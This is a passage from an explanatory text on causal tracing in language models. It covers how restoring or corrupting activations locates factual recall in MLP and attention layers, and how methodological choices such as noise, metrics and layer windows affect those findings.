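Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the damage done by the noise:

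$$TE = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect of the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$, is the amount by which restoring that state raises the probability again:

$$IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

In the Space Needle trace that Hase and colleagues published for GPT-J, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring one hidden state brought the probability back to 0.40. (This value is assumed for the sake of the example.) The indirect effect of that state would be 0.40 − 0.001 = 0.399. As a fraction of the total effect, it would be

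$$\frac{0.40 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.43$$

so this one state would undo about 43% of the damage. The fraction makes it easier to compare facts. If a model gives some other answer a probability of only 0.30 in the clean run, even a complete recovery can't raise it by 0.399.

The term "indirect effect" comes from statistics, where it means an influence that passes through an intermediate factor. A direct effect is fairly easy to define by holding all the intermediate factors fixed, but no set of factors can be held fixed to leave only the indirect effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) instead defined the indirect effect by keeping the cause unchanged and giving the intermediate factor the value it would have had under a different cause. Causal tracing likewise keeps the subject's name noisy and gives one hidden state the value it would have had if the name were clear.

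Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. Restoring a token's state at layer 15 also restores whatever layers 0 to 14 contributed at that token, so the effects of neighbouring layers overlap heavily. Restoring the last token's final-layer state always recovers the full total effect, since the model computes its answer from that state. A map of indirect effects therefore shows where enough information is present to recover the answer, not how much each state contributes to it.

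### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, numbered from 0. They had the model complete prompts from CounterFact and sampled 1,000 in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The corrupted figure is well above zero, probably because the rest of the prompt still narrows down the possible answers.

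Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the indirect effect of restoration was large in two places: the last subject token in the lower-middle layers and the last token of the prompt in the upper layers.

| Restored activations | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Average rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
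| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 32 (centre) | about 8 |

The late site was expected, because the model has to assemble its answer at the last token and attention has to bring the information about the subject there. The early site was the new finding. On average, a single hidden state at layer 15 recovers almost half of the total effect, and it belongs to a token that comes before the question, such as "le" in the Space Needle prompt.

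The early site is ambiguous in the same way as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. The state at layer 15 may already contain the Space Needle's city, or it may only identify the Space Needle so that later layers can look up the city. Restoring the state would raise the probability of "Seattle" in either case, so restoration alone can't distinguish between the two.

The separate results for MLP layers and attention suggest that the MLP layers add most of what is useful at the early site. But these results have low resolution. Restoring the output of one MLP layer or one attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. The peak "at layer 17" is therefore the result of restoring layers 13 to 22. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a window of ten covers more than a third of the network. The need to restore several layers at once suggests that the relevant information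 builds up over many layers.

### What the averages hide

The peak at layer 15 appears in results averaged over many facts, and individual facts vary a good deal. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the probability of the correct answer rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted run. Picking one layer for all prompts gave a gain of 8.7 points. If every fact peaked at the same layer, the two gains would be much closer.

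Hase and colleagues examined this variation across 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. The tracing effect peaked in the lower-middle layers for many facts, but for others it peaked in the first three layers or around layers 16 to 20. An engineer who used the average to find a particular fact could easily look in the wrong layers.

The last subject token isn't always the important one. In "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows" recovered the manufacturer, Microsoft, while restoring them at the last words of the name made little difference. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was apparently "Madame", which would suggest that the answer is in France. In these cases the model seems to use whichever part of the name is informative. In another case, it relied on the word "performing"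 in the prompt to guess that the subject might play the piano, and no stretch of MLP layers within the name was decisive. In CounterFact, a correct answer counts as a known fact even if the model guessed it from such cues.

Tracing also requires a model that gives the correct answer a substantial probability in the clean run. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) repeats the Space Needle experiment on six Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes. Five gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so there was almost nothing to restore. Only the largest, with 12 billion weights, produced a usable trace. In its lower layers, restoring the state at *any* of the subject's three tokens brought back much of the probability, so the information was less concentrated at the end of the name than in the GPT-2 XL averages.

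### Freezing the MLP layers

To test whether the early site depends on further computation by the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues combined restoration with a second intervention. They first recorded the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored one clean hidden state at that token, but forced the MLP layers above it to produce their recorded outputs. The restored state could still travel up through the running sum, and attention could still copy it to other tokens, but the state could no longer change what the MLP layers at its own token added to the sum.

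The reasoning is easiest to follow in the toy model from earlier, where the MLP layer turns the Space Needle's vector from $(2, 1)$ into $(3, 6)$ and the model answers Seattle. Suppose that noise turns the incoming vector into $(1, -1)$. Neither neuron is active for this input, so the layer adds nothing, and the final state $(1, -1)$ gives Seattle only 12%. An experimenter can now restore the clean vector either below or above the MLP layer:

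| Clean vector restored | Probability of Seattle, MLP layer working | Probability of Seattle, MLP output frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Below the MLP layer, $(2, 1)$ | 95% | 27% |
| Above the MLP layer, $(3, 6)$ | 95% | 95% |

A vector restored below the MLP layer identifies the subject, but the layer still has to process it before Seattle becomes the most likely answer, so freezing the layer's output removes most of the benefit of restoring the vector. Above the layer, the hidden state already contains the answer, and freezing makes no difference. The MLP layer must therefore turn the information about the subject into the answer.

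GPT-2 XL behaved similarly. Restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLP layers above were frozen, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The lower states therefore seem to need the MLP layers above them to restore the answer, while the higher states already contain what those layers would have added. This suggests that the MLP layers in between help recall the fact. It is also evidence against the idea that the hidden state at the last subject token only identifies the subject at every layer, with all the facts looked up later at other tokens. If that were true, freezing the MLP layers at the subject would have had little effect.

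Part of the pattern follows from the design. A state restored at the top of the network has no MLP layers above it to freeze, so the difference between the two conditions must eventually disappear. The evidence is how early it disappears. The frozen outputs may also push the hidden state towards a wrong answer, because each was computed from a noisy subject. More of these outputs are added to a state restored low in the network than to one restored high up.

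As a control, Meng and colleagues froze the attention outputs at the same token instead and found no comparable loss. They took this as evidence that MLP layers have a special role. But only one hidden state in the run is clean, so attention at the last subject token draws mostly on the earlier subject tokens, which are still noisy. It has little clean information to contribute even when it isn't frozen. The experiment shows fairly well that recall needs the MLP layers, but it is a poor test of whether recall also needs attention.

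### From GPT-J to the layers that MEMIT edits

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated both experiments on GPT-J, using 501 facts that the model predicted correctly. They again found that MLP layers had a large effect at an early site on the last subject token, and that attention had a large effect at a late site at the end of the prompt.

In GPT-J, however, restoring attention in the very first layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect. The researchers suggested that attention was combining the tokens of the subject's name there. In the Space Needle prompt, for example, the model has to combine the name's three tokens at "le" before it can retrieve facts about it. When Meng and colleagues first saw this pattern in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, they said that attention weights might also store some of the facts. The later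 paper rejected that interpretation because freezing attention hardly changed the effects of restored states. Because that control is weak, the question is probably still open.

Freezing the MLP layers in GPT-J greatly reduced the causal effect of the low layers, and the reduction shrank after layer 8. The researchers used this result to choose which layers to edit with MEMIT, a method that writes thousands of new facts into a model at once. Rank-one editing had changed a single MLP layer, the centre of the MLP effect in the traces (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). MEMIT spreads each change over a range of layers, on the grounds that each MLP layer adds only part of the information to the running sum. The range was layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers.

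These ranges are lower in the network than the usual term, "middle layers", implies. Layer 8 is less than a third of the way up GPT-J, and layer 10 is less than a quarter of the way up GPT-NeoX. The term in later papers is often "early-to-mid" instead.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small by current standards, but researchers have since run the same kind of trace on newer open models. They have mostly found the same early site at the last subject token, though the relative contributions of MLP layers and attention at that site vary more between models.

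*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 correctly predicted facts in each of 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the early MLP layers generally had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, the earliest attention layers also had large effects, in some cases larger than those of the MLP layers.

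Freezing gave a different result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing the MLP layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced the indirect effect by 84%, while freezing attention reduced it by only 8%. Choe and colleagues argued that this understates the role of attention, because information can reach the same token by other routes. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were still plausible objects for that subject. In the Qwen models, removing attention in the early layers lowered the count substantially.

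They concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. The experiments are consistent with that conclusion, but also with attention assembling the name. If attention can't combine "Space" and "Need" with "le", the MLP layers receive an input that doesn't identify the Space Needle, and recall fails no matter where the facts are stored. The blunter test was also somewhat inconsistent with the traces. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it pointed to early attention, although restoring attention at the same token had shown no clear effect.

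Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a milder version of the same difference. In both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the main early effect came from MLP layers at the last subject token, though early attention also contributed to a lesser extent in Qwen. Restoration at the best layer recovered roughly 65% to 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 69% to 77% in Qwen, depending on the model's confidence in the fact.

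They mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In both LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, the early MLP site was at the last subject token, as in ordinary models. There is no obvious reason for the useful information to collect there in a diffusion model, because attention can use words on both sides, which gives the last subject token access to the rest of the prompt, including the relation.

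The effect was weaker and more spread out in LLaDA than in LLaMA, though. When Park and Jo compared facts in which the models had similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect in LLaDA when many activations are restored together. Restoring the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 at the subject's tokens scored 0.917, compared with 0.967 for all layers and 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. The two results are compatible if the information is spread over several tokens and several fairly low layers.

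### The localised-association hypothesis

From their traces, Meng and colleagues proposed a specific mechanism. The MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it. These additions accumulate over several layers at the last subject token. Attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis places a fact in three ways:

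1. in the MLP layers,
2. at middle depth,
3. at the point where the model processes the last subject token.

The third part has the most direct support. Restoring states at that token brings back the answer in every family of models that researchers have traced, and exceptions such as "Windows Media Player" still involve a token within the subject's name. But it would be misleading to say that a fact is "stored" at a token, because a model applies the same weights at every token. The trace shows *when* the model uses the information, which supports little more than the claim that the model retrieves the fact while processing the end of the name.

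The middle-depth result is an average across facts. Because the windows are wide and the results vary from fact to fact, the traces are much better evidence for a broad region in the lower half of the network than for any one layer.

The evidence for the MLP layers is the larger effect of restoring their outputs and the loss of effect from freezing them. The restoration result depends partly on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was much less pronounced. The freezing result is better evidence, and it shows that the computation in these layers matters for recall.

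### From an activation to a weight

Even a perfect trace would not show that the fact is stored in the MLP *weights*, because an MLP layer's output depends on its input as well as its two matrices. The one-layer transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues kept their facts in the subject embeddings, yet freezing the MLP layer's output would have prevented recall, just as in GPT-2 XL. Large models may well work differently, but tracing alone can't establish that they do.

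Restoring a state also hides the contributions of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, but restoring only the attention head's output does not. A trace would therefore highlight the neuron and miss the head, even though the answer depends on both.

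Restoring clean activations tests whether they are *sufficient* to recover an answer. Testing whether they are *necessary* requires damaging them in an otherwise clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If two layers each hold a full copy of a fact, restoring either one brings back the answer, but damaging only one changes nothing. If the model needs two components at once, damaging either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one may do nothing. A bright cell in a trace therefore marks a place from which the model can recover the fact, but it doesn't show that damaging that place would delete the fact.

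Park and Jo tested necessity in the two diffusion models by setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, in an otherwise clean run. The answer's probability fell most in the same region that tracing had picked out, and the two methods ranked the layers almost identically (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). At this token, the MLP layers that are most sufficient for the answer also seem to be the most necessary, at least at a resolution of ten layers. Zeroing is a crude intervention, and neither test identifies which weights are responsible.

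Mixture-of-experts models make it easy to see the difference between locating a layer and locating the weights within it. Each of their MLP layers consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced two such models at the last token of the prompt. They measured how much higher each model scored the true object than a false one, found a layer whose output restored part of that difference, and then tested that layer's experts separately.

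In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer at a time, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about 51% of the layer's average effect. Inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact did not help, so the effect was specific to the fact being tested. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, the most promising expert in the chosen layer did worse than the other active one, but the two together did better than other pairs. Restoring the whole layer had worked in both models, so it did not reveal this difference. Lu and colleagues state that even their expert-level effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

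### Could any middle layer hold any fact?

Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. They reasoned that each of these layers adds to the same running sum, so it should make little difference which one adds a given fact. They also cited earlier work on BERT, which found that exchanging the order of layers changed the model's output very little.

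Tracing shows where a trained model happens to use a fact, but it can't show the conjecture that the fact would have worked equally well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also noted that other researchers had found that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage its performance. Later layers rely on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so the point at which a fact enters the running sum should matter at least somewhat. Testing the conjecture requires changing the model's weights. Meng and colleagues did this with rank-one editing, choosing a single middle layer and trying to write arbitrary new facts into it.

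## How much do the results depend on how the tracing is done?

The results of a causal trace depend on the experimenter's choices as well as the model. Meng and colleagues obscured the subject with noise, measured the probability of the correct answer, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and averaged over prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Each choice had a reasonable alternative, and researchers have since tried most of these alternatives, usually one at a time.

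### Noise or another subject?

Noise is convenient because it works for any prompt. The main alternative is to swap the subject for another real one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". This takes more preparation, since the two prompts need the same number of tokens for their activations to line up. Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs and used each prompt as both the clean and the corrupted version. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49%.

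They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in the original traces. With swapped subjects, the peak almost disappeared. Across different window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. (Both methods also gave large effects in the first three layers, but GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task, so this says little about facts.)

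Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. During training, each token enters the network as one of a fixed set of embeddings. Adding strong noise produces a vector that matches no token, so every later layer receives unfamiliar input.

Their evidence comes from a different task, in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads (the units within an attention layer) that copy the right name to the end, and a second group of heads that largely controls which name they copy. On clean prompts, the copying heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the copying heads divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which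 makes "John" the right answer, the copying heads switched their attention to "John".

Next, they restored the clean outputs of the controlling heads. Recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 means full recovery. The noise had apparently damaged something besides the information it was supposed to remove.

This evidence is tentative, as Zhang and Nanda say, and they don't claim that the traces made with noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't exaggerate every peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a concentration in the MLP layers up to four times sharper than noise did.

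The gap for facts may also arise because the two methods measure different things. A swap leaves intact whatever the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum have in common, so the trace picks up only what separates Paris from Rome. Noise removes the shared information too, so layers that only help the model recognise a famous building can also look important. After a swap, the unrestored tokens also still carry information about the Colosseum, which the restored layers have to outweigh. Either effect could lower the peak after a swap even if the MLP layers were just as important for recall.

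Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the underlying problem more generally. Replacing an activation is meant to delete information, but it can also "spoof" the model by inserting misleading information. To minimize spoofing, they searched for the constant value that least harms the model's predictions across many prompts. On the task with John and Mary, the harm from inserting this constant was, for the median component, 11% of the harm from inserting zeros, 33% of the harm from inserting the component's average, and 18% of the harm from inserting its value on a random other prompt. Most of the harm from these cruder replacements was therefore a side effect of spoofing. Li and Janson also traced factual recall with such constants in place of noise, and found that the constants identified the important components better.

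The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than in the original traces, a model can sometimes still answer correctly, which leaves nothing to restore. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held up under different noise settings, but varying the noise is a weaker check than replacing it with a real name.

Noise and swaps both corrupt only the subject, which partly determines the result in advance. In the lowest layers, the words after the subject have received hardly any information about it, so their hidden states are nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them can do very little. An early site could therefore hardly have appeared anywhere except at the subject. The trace shows which of the subject's tokens matters, and how far up the network, but it can't show that the subject matters more than the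 relation. To find the parts of a model that determine which attribute it recalls, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing the relation instead, for example by comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

### Probability or logit difference?

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Instead of the probability of "Seattle", an experimenter can measure the logit difference between "Seattle" and a chosen wrong answer:

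$$LD = \text{logit(Seattle)} - \text{logit(Paris)}$$

The two measures can rank components differently. Suppose the model chooses among "Seattle", another city and "the", and noise has left "the" with the highest score. Restoring component A raises the score of "Seattle" by 1, while restoring component B raises each city's score by 2.

| Run | Seattle | Paris | the | Probability of Seattle | Logit difference |
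|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11% | 0 |
| A restored | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 1 |
| B restored | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% | 0 |

Component B is more important when measured by probability, although it only makes the model more likely to name *some* city. Only A favours the correct city, so A is more important when measured by logit difference.

Probability also changes unevenly as a logit rises. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their trace of an Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium, a modest increase in the logit difference around layer 17 shows up as a jump in probability. A gradual build-up over many layers can therefore look like a sudden change at one layer.

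For facts, the choice of measure mostly affects how much the last subject token stands out. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs across all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

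With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total than the last subject token. Using a swap instead of noise raises the last subject token's total relative to that of the middle tokens, whichever measure is used. The swap therefore gives stronger evidence for the role of the last subject token, but weaker evidence for a peak in the middle layers.

Both measures can be misleading. A probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that work *against* the correct answer. In the original GPT-2 XL traces, the corrupted runs still gave the correct answer a probability of about 8.5% on average, so such a component could lower the average by at most 8.5 percentage points. The logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. This is a particular risk after a swap, since the corrupted model strongly favours the wrong answer and almost any further damage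 will lower that logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where the results conflict.

### One layer or ten?

Restoring a single MLP layer had so little effect that Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten layers at once. Some of the resulting blur comes from the overlap between windows. If only one layer mattered, its effect would appear in each of the ten windows that contain it, and the trace would show a plateau ten layers wide.

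Zhang and Nanda tested whether windows also change the height of the peak. They restored each MLP layer on its own, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. If the layers worked independently, the two would be roughly equal. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original traces, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer trace had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

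Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from entering the running sum through any of its MLP layers, whereas restoring one layer leaves its neighbours adding wrong information. The layers may also do something together that none can do alone, such as raising the correct answer above its rivals. Only the second reason would make the window a meaningful unit of the model. They advise starting with single layers and widening the window only if the effects are too small to see.

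### Restoring or corrupting?

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether those activations are sufficient for the answer. An experimenter can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two tests can disagree.

In a simple example, components A and B both feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. A correct value is 1 and a corrupted value is 0. C might be an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

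| Experiment | A | B | C as an AND gate | C as an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, A and B are each necessary but not sufficient, so only the corrupting experiment finds them. With the OR gate, each is sufficient but not necessary, so only the restoring experiment finds them.

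*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a more general version of this result and adds a third type, the ADDER gate, which both experiments recover in full. By this reasoning, the original traces could have missed layers that are necessary for recall but can't bring back an answer alone, because those traces only restored activations. Wide windows help because restoring A and B together satisfies an AND gate, but they also hide which kind of gate it was.

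Tracing and zeroing identified the same MLP layers in the diffusion models that Park and Jo studied. A third method, which multiplies each activation by its gradient, identified the same token and layers. This agreement is expected if the layers mostly add to a shared sum, as in an ADDER gate. But Park and Jo zeroed ten layers at a time, and two redundant layers in the same window would be zeroed together, so the agreement doesn't rule out OR gates at a finer scale. Zeroing also caused the most spoofing of the replacements Li and Janson compared.

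### Recall or a good guess?

All these variations concern the experiment, but the choice of prompts may matter just as much. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or may only have noticed that the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B that try to separate such cases:

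| Group | How the researchers chose it | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct, stable across rewordings, a well-known subject, no obvious cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |
| Heuristic | An invented subject, a stable answer, one obvious cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan |
| Guess | A little-known subject, an answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (in fact Berlin) |
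| Ordinary text | A sentence whose next word is not a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the |

"Stable" means that the answer was among the model's top three for at least five wordings. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to judge whether a subject was well known.

They then traced 1,000 prompts from each group with the original settings and divided each effect by the damage the noise had done. In GPT-2 XL, only the recall group showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For heuristics, no single place was decisive. For guesses and ordinary text, the MLP layers near the top of the network mattered most, at the last token of the prompt. Results were broadly the same in both Llama models. The traces differed enough that a small neural network could identify the group from a trace 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

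Saynova and colleagues next traced a mixture of about one-third recall, one-third heuristics and one-third guesses. The mixture reproduced the pattern from the original study, even though two-thirds of the prompts didn't show it on their own. This can easily happen when results are averaged. In the original traces, the hidden state at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL raised the correct answer's probability by 8.7 points on average. A typical prompt could have gained about 8.7 points, or a third of the prompts could have gained 24 and the rest 1.

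CounterFact may well be such a mixture. Of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 in which the wording or a person's name might give away the answer. For instance, "MacApp, a product created by" suggests Apple. About 478 others had a well-known subject and no such cue, so they are plausible cases of recall. Most of the rest were about obscure subjects that the model had probably not memorised.

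A few prompts were unsuitable. For 22, obscuring the subject made the original answer *more* likely. Others ended in phrases such as "plays the sport of ice", which the model can complete with "hockey" without knowing the subject. Eight contained the word "not". One of these was about a field in which a medical association does not have expertise, but "medicine" was counted as correct. Unsuitable prompts still appear in newer work. Lu and colleagues illustrate their 2026 traces with "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", whose answer is the first word of the subject.

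These counts could be too high or too low. The model might know a fact even when the filters detect a cue in the prompt, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters miss some cues. The groups also differ in more than the presence of recall. Within each group, prompts where the model gave its answer a low probability had larger effects at the last token, so part of the contrast may reflect the model's confidence. The 1,322 prompts in the recall group for GPT-2 XL also cover only 191 different facts.

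The results still support the original hypothesis about recall, since the peak is clearest where recall is most likely. But they undermine using the CounterFact average to describe how the model answers a typical factual prompt. If an answer came from a guess based on a name, an engineer who wants to correct it has little reason to expect a stored fact at the peak.

### Tracing sets of components

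If layers or neurons interact, scoring them one by one can miss the most important combinations. Checking every combination is impossible, however. DistilGPT2, a small model with six layers, has 4,608 MLP output coordinates, which already make 10.6 million pairs. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced this search with gradual optimisation. (They call the coordinates neurons, but these are entries in the MLP layer's output vector rather than the intermediate units inside the layer.)

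Their method corrupts activations in a clean run, so it looks for sets that are jointly necessary. Each component $i$ gets a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its current output $h_i$ with its output $h'_i$ from a corrupted run:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h'_i$$

Gradient descent then adjusts all the dials at once to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

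where $\ell$ measures the effect on the output. The first term rewards a large effect. The second keeps the set small, and the third pushes each dial towards 0 or 1, so that every component ends up either in the set or out of it.

Yan and colleagues first confirmed that the effects of components interact. For pairs of components in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect, $\ell_{ij} - \ell_i - \ell_j$, which would give zero if the components were independent. The result would be positive for an OR gate, because the answer is lost only when both inputs are corrupted. On two tests of gender bias, it was clearly different from zero for some pairs of attention heads and some pairs of MLP layers.

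For facts, they compared three ways of choosing up to 10% of the coordinates, using 200 CounterFact prompts and two small models:

| Way of choosing the set | Effect in DistilGPT2 | Effect in GPT-2 small | Time for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual scores | 25 | 108 | 32 hours |
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 112 | 239 | 4 hours |
| Joint search | 286 | 8,376 | 8 minutes |

The joint search found sets with much larger effects in a fraction of the time. The best random sets also did better than the sets of individually strongest coordinates, which suggests that individual scores are a poor predictor of a group's effect.

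The size of the gain is hard to interpret, though. Yan and colleagues define the effect for facts as the fall in the correct answer's probability, which can't exceed 1, yet they report values in the thousands. The ranking of the methods may still be right. When they searched only among attention heads, using two gender-bias datasets, the gains over individual scores were mostly small in the GPT-2 models.

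The search also favors sets that damage the model in any way. On one of the gender-bias datasets, it chose more coordinates in the first layer than individual scoring did. GPT-2's first MLP layer affects every task, so some of the sets might work by disrupting the model in general. The method gives good reason not to rely on single-component scores, but it hasn't yet shown more accurately where large models recall facts.

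### Which of the original findings survive?

The evidence for the late site, where attention brings information to the end of the prompt, holds up best under these checks. None of them gives much reason to doubt it, and Park and Jo found the site in all four models they traced.

The finding of an early site holds in a weaker form. Restoring clean activations at the subject brings back the answer under both kinds of corruption, although an early site could hardly have appeared at any other tokens. The evidence that the *last* subject token is special is less secure. Its effect is strong with swapped subjects when the metric is probability, marginal with swapped subjects when the metric is logit difference, and absent from Zhang and Nanda's totals with noise and logit difference.

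The role of the middle MLP layers is the hardest to judge. Noise and wide windows account for much of the sharp peak in the original traces, so the peak can't identify a precise layer. These layers still seem likely to make a broad contribution, because the peak is clearest for prompts that probably involve real recall, and zeroing the same broad region does the most damage in the models where Park and Jo tried it. However, Saynova and colleagues kept the original noise and windows when they isolated recall, so their peak might also shrink if they replaced the noise with real subjects.

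## How does a recalled fact reach the answer?

Causal tracing points to two sites, one at the end of the subject's name and one at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show what happens between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from one site to the other in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They described recall as a process with three stages:

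1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last subject token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state and add it at the final token.

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model has no access to "is owned by" when it processes "Music", so the first stage can only collect general information about the company. The second stage adds to the final token, "by", the information that the answer should be an owner. The third stage then retrieves "Apple".

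Meng and colleagues had already proposed that MLP layers enrich the subject's representation and that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. The separate path for the relation is new, as is the claim that attention selects one attribute from many.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Only attention moves information from one token to another, so an experimenter can test a suspected path by cutting it. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. An attention head at token $r$ computes a score $s_{rc}$ for itself and every earlier token $c$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

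$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}+M_{rc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{rc'}+M_{rc'}}}$$

$M_{rc}$ is normally zero. Setting it to $-\infty$ makes the attention weight exactly zero. Suppose that at "by" one head has scores of 2 for "Music", 1 for "owned" and 0 for "by" itself, and ignore the other tokens. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking "Music" changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The head no longer takes anything from "Music", but it takes about three times as much from the other two tokens, so blocking does not perfectly isolate the effect of losing "Music".

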